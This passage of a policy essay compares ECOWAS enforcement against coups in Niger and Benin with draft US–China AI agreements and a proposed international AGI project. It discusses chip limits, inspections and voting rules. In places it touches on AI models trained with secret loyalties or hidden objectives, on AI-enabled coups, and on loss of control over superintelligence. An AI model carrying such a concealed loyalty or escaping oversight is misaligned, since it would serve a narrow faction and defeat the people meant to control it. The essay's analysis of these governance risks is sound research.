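The sanctions' share of the damage is hard to work out. The World Bank's *Niger anticipates economic recovery on the back of oil revenues* (2024) puts growth in 2023 at 2 per cent, against a pre-coup forecast of 6.9 per cent. The World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook for Niger* (2024) estimated that extreme poverty had risen to 52 per cent, but attributed the rise to the coup, the sanctions, lost financing and a poor harvest together. The Bank later lowered its poverty figure for 2023 to 47.8 per cent, according to Africa News Agency's *Niger*. Some donors would have withdrawn aid after the coup even if ECOWAS had done nothing.

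The sanctions may even have helped the junta by giving it a foreign enemy to blame. In HumAngle's *Turmoil, Blackouts And Blockades* (2023), a trader stuck at the border said many people still supported the coup despite the power cuts. In December 2023, Obasi (2023), an analyst at the International Crisis Group, urged ECOWAS to target the interests of the junta's leaders, because the existing sanctions were punishing the people of Niger and northern Nigeria.

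Members of ECOWAS can free themselves from its protocols by leaving the bloc with a year's notice, and the states that most needed restraining did so. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced their withdrawal in January 2024. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger the next month, but the three left anyway in January 2025, taking 16 per cent of the bloc's population and 7 per cent of its economy. Two months later, Niger's military ruler took office as president for a five-year transition.

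### Benin, December 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Talon's government asked Nigeria for help. Nigerian aircraft struck the plotters' positions within hours, and the attempt failed the same day. Jamestown Foundation's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* reports that the strikes killed several plotters. ECOWAS then sent soldiers from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone under the coup provision in Article 25 of its 1999 protocol (PRNigeria, *NAF Sustains Operations in Republic of Benin Following Failed Coup Attempt*, 2025). According to African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025), this was the first military intervention to stop a coup under the protocol.

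Nigeria had its own reasons to act. CFR (2025), an American foreign policy institute, suggests that a successful coup in Benin would have left Nigeria almost encircled by military regimes. Obasi adds in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that the Nigerian president wanted to recover prestige he had lost over Niger, and that some Nigerians accused him of serving French interests. This suggests that ECOWAS can rely on Nigeria only when Nigeria has something to gain, though these motives don't make the intervention wrong.

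Timing probably mattered more than the legal text. In Benin, the president was still free and most of the army still obeyed him, so outsiders only had to help the side that was already winning, whereas in Niger they would have had to defeat an army.

### Do suspension and sanctions work?

Africa had about four coup attempts a year between 1960 and 2000, and about two a year over the next two decades, according to data collected by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. In *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014* (2016), Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel found that coups became less likely after the continent's governments adopted rules against them. But the Cold War had also ended and many African economies were growing, and it is difficult to separate these causes. Coups then returned under the same rules, and Okafor and Nwajiaku count at least five successful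 ones in West Africa between 2020 and 2023.

In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups before 1991 led to lasting rule by the new leaders, while most after 1991 led to competitive elections within five years. Countries that depended heavily on Western aid held elections soonest, which suggests that outside pressure matters when the regime needs the money. In *Are Democratic Sanctions Really Counterproductive?* (2015), Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman studied sanctions on authoritarian states from 1990 to 2010. Sanctions in general did not make the targets more democratic, but those explicitly aimed at democracy were associated with higher democracy scores and a greater chance that the leader would lose power. However, governments may choose to impose such sanctions where they already expect them to succeed.

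The harms of sanctions are better established than the benefits. The study described in allAfrica's *Economic Sanctions Need a Rethink* covered 90 developing countries between 2000 and 2022 and found that sanctions raised food prices and hurt the poor most. This evidence favours measures against named leaders over measures against whole economies. It does not show that suspension alone deters coups, since hardly any study isolates its effect, and coup leaders who expect to control a country may not care much about losing its seat at meetings.

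Suspension has not brought quick returns to civilian rule. At the end of 2025, seven AU members were suspended: Burkina Faso, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan. Sudan had been suspended since 2021. In August 2026, Africa Intelligence reported in *The African Union's unilateral move has shaken the Quintet* (2026) that the head of the AU Commission was moving closer to the position of General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who led Sudan's 2021 coup.

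Coup leaders can also outlast a suspension by winning an election they organise themselves. The AU lifted Gabon's suspension in April 2025 after the general who had seized power in 2023 won the presidency. The Charter's ban on such candidates is meant to prevent this, but it deters future plotters less each time the AU overlooks it.

### Why soldiers face penalties that presidents avoid

Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, introduced a constitution in 2020 that let him run for a third term. Protesters died, but ECOWAS imposed no sanctions. When soldiers overthrew him in September 2021, ECOWAS suspended Guinea within three days. Okafor and Nwajiaku similarly criticise the African Union and ECOWAS for failing to respond meaningfully when Côte d'Ivoire's president won a third term after changing the constitution. He won a fourth term in October 2025, and two months later Ivorian soldiers were in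 Benin to defend constitutional order there.

ECOWAS responded within hours to the coup attempt in Benin, but it had imposed no penalty over the country's election. In the months before the attempt, Benin's election authorities had rejected the main opposition party's presidential candidate, and its parliament had lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. Talon was not standing again, and none of this justified a coup.

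There is a reasonable case for keeping the trigger narrow. Everyone can see when soldiers have arrested a president, so members can respond before the new regime settles in. A constitutional amendment may be popular, and a foreign council that struck it down would be deciding how another country governs itself. Countries also disagree about term limits, and many established democracies do not limit how long a prime minister can serve. Governments might never have agreed to a broader rule in 2000. A rule that covered every flawed election would also give powerful states many more chances to target their enemies.

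The counterargument is that a narrow trigger makes the rule protect whoever already holds power. The presidents who enforce the rule are also the people a wider rule would restrain. In May 2015, ECOWAS leaders discussed limiting every president in the region to two terms, but dropped the idea after The Gambia and Togo objected. BusinessLIVE's *Curb your enthusiasm* (2017) observes that regional organisations strongly prefer stability and tend to regard sitting governments as its guarantors. Protecting those governments can lead to the coups the rule is meant to prevent. Condé's third term gave his soldiers a popular excuse to overthrow him, and citizens who have seen ECOWAS ignore one kind of power grab may not be very upset when it fails to stop another.

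The argument against seems stronger to me in principle, but gradual abuse is hard to recognise. As with AI-enabled coups, one answer is to tie the rule to steps that are easy to see. *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union* argues that the AU should monitor constitutional changes and enforce democratic standards when members make them. A simple version would require a regional court to review any amendment that lets the sitting president stay longer. Members could then refuse to recognise the extra term if the president ignored the ruling. ECOWAS already has one rule of this kind. Article 2 of the 2001 protocol forbids substantial changes to electoral laws in the six months before an election unless most political actors agree, but the protocol attaches no specific penalty to breaking this rule.

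### What the neighbours were entitled to do

A coup, whether or not it is AI-enabled, mainly wrongs the citizens who can no longer choose their government. Neighbours may also suffer from refugees, lost trade or weaker cooperation against armed groups, but Nigeria and Senegal had stronger interests of this kind than most states that voted with them.

A coup usually disables the domestic courts, and an outside court may not be much more effective against soldiers. In December 2023, the ECOWAS court ordered Niger to free its deposed president, Mohamed Bazoum, and the junta ignored the order. An outside court could do more good when a president extends his term, because the domestic courts may still be open but full of his appointees.

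Breaches of these rules are easier to verify than those in the other cases. The plotters in Benin announced their coup on television. In The Gambia, the electoral commission had published the result and the loser, Jammeh, had congratulated the winner. A rigged election is much harder to prove, particularly when the government keeps observers out, as Jammeh did with ECOWAS observers.

The three cases differ in the harm they did or risked. Suspension, visa bans and frozen personal assets did little harm to ordinary people, and every member had accepted that the organisation might suspend it. Force was defensible in The Gambia and Benin because the recognised president wanted it and a quick success was likely. An invasion of Niger could have started a war among four or more states. I think the blockade was also wrong, at least once it was clear that the junta would not give way, because children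 were suffering from a policy that was not working.

### If the offender were a leading AI power

If a president or general used AI to seize power in the United States or China, other countries would lack most of what helped ECOWAS in The Gambia. Nobody could credibly threaten to invade either country, and either could veto even a supportive Security Council resolution like the one on The Gambia. Niger relied on Nigeria for electricity, but much of the world relies on American and Chinese technology, so a trade ban might hurt the countries imposing it more than the regime.

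The United States and China have also agreed in advance to less outside enforcement than members of the African Union and ECOWAS have. The United States belongs to the Organization of American States, which can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote if someone overthrows its elected government by force, as it did with Honduras in 2009. Suspension would hardly worry a ruler in Washington. China has joined no organisation with a comparable rule.

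Foreign recognition of the rightful president helps partly by showing officers whose orders will count when the crisis is over, and in The Gambia the army's chief did change sides. Recognition would also have less effect on an automated force built to obey one person, because the force would follow that person's orders no matter whom other governments recognized.

Other states could cut off the new ruler's chip supplies and deny the ruler control of state assets abroad. These measures would work slowly, and a ruler with enough chips in stock could wait them out. It seems better to act before the plotters have won, as Nigeria did in Benin. But Nigeria acted at the president's request, and a president who was seizing power would not ask for intervention. States would therefore need a trigger for intervention that covers sitting presidents and does not depend on their consent at the time.

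## Two draft US–China agreements: AI 2040 Plan A and the MIRI treaty

Nobody can send troops to restore constitutional order in Washington or Beijing, so the two leading AI powers will probably obey only limits they have accepted and can enforce on each other. Two research groups have drafted detailed agreements of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026, describes Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

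Both drafts concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work, and both rest mainly on the argument from consequences. Both are meant to stop people from losing control of AI, but only Plan A is also meant to stop a few people from using AI to control everyone else.

Neither agreement is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the MIRI treaty does not exist yet, and Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

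### What Plan A would require

Plan A is a response to the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better successors. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments become frightened enough to make a deal in 2029.

Under Plan A, the US and China first declare where their AI chips are, how many they have and how many more their factories are making, and each lets the other inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that sellers' records and the power demand of large data centres should reveal about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The owners would move these to licensed data centres that both governments could audit. The plan assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5 per cent. By the plan's calculation, a secret project with so few chips would need more than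 a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Companies then stop training new models for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Training resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. Training stops again later in the 2030s, once AI systems match the best human experts, and restarts only when researchers know how to control more capable systems. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040, but governments could wait longer.

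Throughout, companies practise "total research transparency". They publish how they design and train their models, how they try to make them safe, and a running log of what their research data centres are doing. Customers' conversations and the finished models' weights stay private. Each country regulates its own companies instead of answering to a world regulator, and everyone else can see how well it does so.

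Under the last part of the deal, each side must be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Both countries would keep building them, so if the agreement collapsed, they would race with far more chips than they had in 2029. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, describes two ways to arrange this. Chips could require a regular code from the rival government and stop working without it. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China builds in Canada. If either side tried to seize the other's buildings, the owners would presumably wreck the chips first. Kokotajlo thinks this is much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Virginia.

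### How open research is meant to spread power

Under Plan A, outsiders could look up how a company trained its models. If a widely used model were found to favour the company that made it, they could judge whether the company intended this, whereas at present they can only guess. They could also judge whether a president had secretly ordered developers to make military AI loyal to the president personally. Rival companies would have a strong motive to search each other's records for evidence of such abuses. This is an advantage over relying on a few official auditors, whom a company might fool or a government might corrupt.

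Publication should also prevent a runaway lead, because competitors can copy a published method. A company six months ahead could gain an overwhelming advantage during an intelligence explosion, but at Plan A's slower pace its rivals would have time to catch up. AI 2040 Plan A forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

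The second argument seems stronger than the first, because a rival that copies a method can test whether it works, while someone looking for a secret loyalty may not know what to look for. A developer might hide a loyalty in the training data, most of which would be kept in a closed database that only AI auditors could read in full. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the one team without access to the training data failed to find the hidden objective. Outsiders would also need proof that the deployed model came from the published process.

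Kokotajlo accepts that transparency alone would not stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. In one of the war games he has run, developers made AI safe, but the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. Other governments and many Americans tried to stop this, without much success.

### What the MIRI draft would require

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits are based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications, used to train a model.

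| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training a new model with that much compute would take about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

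To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would trace chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 H100s, leading Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to the monitored chips to make sure the owners were running old models and not training forbidden ones.

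Counting chips would not be enough, because better training methods need less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take under 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers would no longer need permission. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used no new methods. This is more practical than it sounds, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but it would still mean monitoring people who have done nothing wrong.

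Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If that failed, members could impose economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows targeted cyber and military operations to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

An American–Chinese treaty could not make such an attack lawful against a country that had not joined. Self-defence would hardly apply, since training a model is hard to classify as an armed attack. The Security Council could authorise force, and might do so more readily than in most AI disputes, because the United States and China, two of the members most likely to use a veto, would be on the same side. But it would still need reliable evidence about what was happening inside a data centre.

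The treaty's stated purpose is to prevent premature superintelligence, which doesn't cover how members govern their own people. A government could use today's models to track every dissident in the country without defeating that purpose. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance and extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive both.

Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument is reasonable for someone who thinks superintelligence is close and that its makers could control it, but it doesn't justify leaving domestic protections out of the treaty. They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries, and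 transparency, all of which a treaty could make compulsory.

### Why chips give states leverage

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. A handful of companies design them, and only a few factories, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. A state that controls part of this supply can slow down a developer in another country without entering that country.

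The United States already does this alone. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). Overseas data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

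This puts real pressure on China, but it does not enforce a shared safeguard. The rule depends on who gets the computing power and does not require American companies to limit anything. A Chinese company therefore cannot escape it by being careful, and China has a strong reason to build its own chips, which will weaken the next restriction. Under either draft agreement, China would accept limits because the United States accepted them too.

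A state that acts alone also has trouble stopping chips from leaking. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company with Chinese backing, of diverting up to $2 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips to Indonesia and Malaysia, where Chinese users might have had access to them. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy about 4,000 times as many H100s as the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. Inspectors would be more likely to find such chips if both governments wanted them to.

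### Settling disputes without destruction

Plan A has detailed arrangements for inspecting data centres and for destroying them, but very few intermediate measures. In the scenario, governments forbid a training method if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that invents a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. This makes them more useful but may undo the techniques that keep them safe. If China's regulator allowed the method, the United States could complain, impose tariffs or not invite China to the Olympics. If the United States was frightened enough, it could destroy China's data centres, though it would expect to lose its own.

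Critics object that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by comparing their strength. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for hearing disputes. Leaders might refuse to give a rival the ability to cripple their economy if they don't know what would lead it to do so. In nuclear deterrence, radar can give clear warning of missiles, but experts could easily disagree about whether a new training method was dangerous. A country that relied less on AI than its rival might also trigger the destruction to get ahead.

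The authors reply that they debated how much procedure to include and would welcome a better procedure. They also think openness and mutual destruction would be safer than today's race, even without further rules. This may be true, but governments might still refuse to sign.

An AI agreement could probably close this gap by borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a deadlock cannot stop a challenge inspection. Either government could suspend a disputed training run for 60 days while technical experts from several countries examined it. If the two sides still disagreed, the suspension could continue unless a large majority of members voted to lift it, so neither country would have to trust a third with the deciding vote. A yearly limit on suspensions would stop either government from using them to harass the other.

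### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, raises a different worry in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He argues that the deal would stockpile the fuel for an intelligence explosion and then rely on a threat of mutual destruction that might not be carried out.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson applies this estimate to the growth in compute the plan would allow. If the explosion would have taken a year with 2030 compute, the effect would be roughly as follows.

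| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

Inspectors who took a few days to notice a breach could therefore be too late. Even if they noticed at once, Davidson doubts that governments would act. If the United States cheated, China could destroy America's data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or spare them and join the race. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack, but here it would discourage China from punishing the breach. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, and would expect to lose its own. By then, these losses could amount to most of the physical economy of both countries.

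Kokotajlo replies that destruction ought to be expensive, because otherwise governments would threaten it in disputes over tariffs. He thinks that if they held back, it would be because they judged the danger fairly small. But a leader might also hold back because the economic loss was certain and the danger was not. Kokotajlo concedes that regulators could misjudge the danger, and calls this his main concern.

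Davidson leans towards limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but points out that an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once it has been invented. Extra chips would also let developers use AI designs that are less efficient but easier to understand. As another possible fix, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres after a breach without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also let an AI's mistake ruin two economies, which is hard to reconcile with the human control that most proposed safeguards are meant to preserve.

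### Private use and open-weight models

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after 2030, but it would not restrict existing ones. Plan A warns that a secret project could use a powerful open model to start an intelligence explosion, or that terrorists could remove the model's safeguards and use it to design a biological weapon.

Critics value these models because a newspaper or a small company can run one on its own machines, where no government or AI company sees the questions. They compare this to encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it, because they can switch to it if they need to and its users do not stand out.

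The critics also worry about the licensed data centres, where governments would have physical access to the equipment that handles people's requests. The plan includes a promise that some services will keep no record of these requests, but it caps those services at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, compared with 100 billion for services without that promise. If the industry reached both limits, the promise would cover about one-millionth of the computing capacity.

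Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing its chip rules to those for addictive medicines, which require manufacturers to register and accept inspections without disrupting ordinary life. Nobody would search laptops, because training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander adds that the Trump administration already introduced several chip controls in January 2026, including identity checks on customers and certified physical security. He accepts that the ban on new open-weight models restricts freedom, though he suspects they may soon become too expensive to give away.

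The comparison with medicines works for chips but not for conversations. A pharmacy's records show that someone takes Xanax, but their questions to an AI model could reveal their illnesses, politics and plans for the next week. Alexander is right that companies can already read many of these conversations and that governments can demand them. But if governments had direct access, companies would lose the chance to refuse.

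As a technical solution, Kokotajlo suggests that a government could send an AI auditor to a person's device to answer one question, such as whether the owner is a terrorist, after which the auditor would delete itself. This would limit how much the government learned, but it could still ask any question. A repressive government could find out whether the owner had criticised the ruling party without having to read their messages.

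Plan A's authors have also said that it would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models and with much more private use. If so, negotiators should start from that version and make anyone who wants the tighter restrictions justify them. The MIRI draft has a similar problem, since anyone who needed more than 16 H100s to run an existing model would have to run it at a monitored site.

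### The version that keeps power

The critics' most serious objection is that governments could turn any plan for sharing power into one that doesn't share it. Because the American and Chinese governments would be in charge, they could always adopt the inspections, the limits on companies and the ban on open models, then drop the privacy rules and keep the research to themselves. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government might pass only the parts that concentrate power.

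AI 2040 Plan A answers that concentration is a matter of degree. It says that a group of governments that includes some real democracies is far better than one dictator, and that every other plan has the same weakness, except perhaps shutting down advanced AI. It adds that more companies, more countries and a better-informed public would make each abuse harder. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to an unrestricted race, but it does not explain what would keep the less concentrated arrangement in place.

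Each government has a selfish reason to keep its access to the other's research, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the other is cheating. But they could keep that access by opening their records only to each other. Publication is for everyone else, so they could drop it more easily.

Other countries could make it harder for the US and China to keep the research secret. The deal needs hosts for the data centres, and Kokotajlo suggests that a country such as Mongolia might demand access to what happens inside them. If each host received its own copy of the research logs and had a legal duty to publish them, Washington and Beijing could not restore secrecy just by agreeing between themselves, though they could still put pressure on Mongolia, which borders China.

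The scenario ends with a more radical protection against coups. Once people are very certain that AI systems are trustworthy, governments give those systems final control over nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use the weapons to seize power. Human leaders in each country keep making ordinary policy. This might stop a coup, but only if nobody had corrupted the systems first. People would also have little chance of correcting a mistake. The arrangement would cross a red line that the organisers of the Global Call suggest, against letting AI make nuclear launch decisions.

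### Applying the four questions

Both drafts respond to the danger that someone could lose control of superintelligence, which could kill people in every country, including those whose governments had no part in building it. Plan A also indirectly protects people whose own leaders might use AI against them, by making such plans easier to discover. The MIRI draft protects them from a ruler with superintelligence but offers hardly any protection from one with today's AI.

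Domestic law is not enough because if one country pauses AI development, its rivals may continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Kokotajlo is more hopeful about starting at home, since he thinks much Chinese progress comes from copying American work. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. He suggests, for example, that companies use at least 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, which would leave less for building the next model. Regulating first could show China that the offer was serious, and it would give Americans some protection even if the talks failed.

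Outsiders can verify the number of chips in large data centres fairly well. A ban on research is much harder to check, because a few people can develop an idea without a data centre. Open research is easier to check, since thousands of competitors can look for a breach. Neither draft gives outsiders a good way to find out whether a government is using permitted AI to persecute its people.

Inspections and export controls would do much less harm than an uncontrolled superintelligence. If the risk of extinction is anywhere near the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues cite, even burdensome limits would pass the instrumental test. But a long halt would delay useful medicines, and it might not last. In about two of Kokotajlo's war games, governments restricted compute without opening up research, made little progress on safety, and then lost control of AI after a new American administration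 lifted the limits. Military strikes are harder to justify. Strikes on a nuclear power could cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent, and strikes on a weaker country would enforce rules that the initial two-member council could change without that country's consent.

### Trusting governments that repress at home

China uses AI surveillance against the Uyghur minority. The US government's abuses are not on that scale, but it buys data on its own people without a warrant and, as a court found, unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. People in other countries can fairly ask why they should rely on these two governments to protect their rights.

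Controls on chips depend less on trust than they might seem to. The Soviet Union was still imprisoning dissidents when it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, but it let American inspectors in and destroyed the missiles the treaty banned. Each side monitored the other for its own safety. The United States and China would have a similar reason to count each other's chips, and people everywhere would benefit even if neither government cared about them.

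The same motive does not extend to protecting domestic rights. China gains nothing by protecting Americans from surveillance, and an American president might stop criticizing repression in Xinjiang in return for a better deal on compute. Two governments that need each other's cooperation also have a reason to help each other stay in power. The agreement could therefore make them less willing to object to each other's repression than they are now.

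The Helsinki Final Act, a security agreement signed in 1975, suggests a partial remedy. In it, the Soviet Union promised to respect human rights in exchange for recognition of Europe's post-war borders. It broke that promise and jailed many of the people who set up a group in Moscow to monitor compliance. But 35 states had signed, so the dissidents had a published text to cite and foreign governments that could raise their cases at later meetings. An AI agreement could include a similar promise, bar governments from using inspection data against their own citizens, and give other members the right to see the records and complain. Those members would guard the promise better than either superpower, though they could do little more than publicise a breach unless they had something the superpowers needed.

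## A shared AGI project with divided control

America needs things from its allies, such as Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean memory chips. The allies could use this to demand a share of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work as well as people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a joint project that would give them that share. Several governments would build AGI together under American leadership and ban their own companies from building it separately. A body with that monopoly could prevent a lot of misuse, but it could also become the concentration of power its founders wanted to avoid.

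The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. In a forum version, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people intend. But the note is more specific than most proposals of its kind, so readers can work out who could overrule whom.

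### How the project would work

"Intelsat for AGI" proposes a shared project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. The founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan matters at least as much to that supply chain, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

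Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's ceiling. They would also have to let the project check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage. The project aims to get far enough ahead that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

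A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. In return, it would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in products made with AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Outside countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. A government could use permitted AI to jail its critics and remain in good standing, because the conditions do not cover how it treats its own people.

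Two physical controls are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers can already split a key into nine parts so that any six will rebuild it, while five reveal nothing.

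Splitting the key protects a stored model better than one in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might copy them then. A kill switch would not affect a copy already moved elsewhere. The author also doubts that the United States would accept the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If ownership followed the founders' shares in the project, the eight allies together could destroy less than a quarter of the chips.

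### The voting arithmetic

Only governments could vote, in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, and countries in good standing would share 10 per cent. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends this by arguing that the allies would get most of the benefit from influence over a few important decisions, and that this arrangement is more feasible. However, routine decisions can matter a great deal. Whoever chooses the staff and controls their access to the training code may be able to insert a secret loyalty into the AI without a vote.

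Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what the AI's basic instructions may contain, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). If every share carried a vote, the United States would be 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds. The other eight founders' combined 15 per cent would be just enough to close that gap, but only if all eight agreed. The nine could then pass any decision, even if every other government objected.

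The result changes if companies buy the shares. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 votes would remain, and the United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. It would have the same percentage on the first day, before anyone had bought shares, assuming that unsold shares carry no votes. The note is unclear on whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes. If it does not, the American share of the votes would be even higher.

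| Who holds the 23 per cent | US share of votes if countries in good standing vote | US share if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Other governments | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the bottom row, only the founders' rule would make the United States consult anyone, because it would still need the support of five of its eight allies. But the draft treaty at the end of the note omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States could then act alone to choose the AI's basic instructions, decide which countries were in good standing and amend the treaty. The omission may well be an oversight in an unfinished draft, but it would remove the main limit on American power.

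The original Intelsat had a stronger rule. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes worth 12.5 per cent from other members. The United States could not make those decisions alone, however many of the other shares went to companies. For some decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. An AGI treaty could likewise require a fixed number of votes from governments other than the United States.

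Neither rule would help if the United States broke the treaty. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could veto any penalty against itself, much as it can in the Security Council. A simple remedy would be to stop an accused member from voting on its own case. The UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though not when it votes on sanctions or force.

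### How the project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives an argument for taking this possibility seriously, which has roughly three steps.

1. If people can control AGI at all, someone has to choose its basic instructions and settle cases that they leave unclear. The obvious choice is the project's governing board.
2. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project may gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very rapidly and disarm other countries without bloodshed.
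3. Unless other states acted quickly, they could no longer restrain the project. It would in effect govern the world, and would give up power only if it chose to.

The second step is the doubtful one. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but accepts that nobody knows how fast it would be or how long it would last. If rivals caught up within a few months, the project would be more like a powerful cartel than a government.

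Sharing the project among allies makes the third step more likely. If the United States built AGI alone, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, and other countries could threaten worse. A consortium that included those countries would control more of the supply chain and have fewer potential enemies. The allies would have exchanged their power to resist the project from outside for votes within it, and the arithmetic above shows that those votes might give them little control.

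Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to one government, because each member would fear the others and demand checks on them. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version, illustrates this with a simple model in which any given democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If four leaders would all have to cooperate to do this, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

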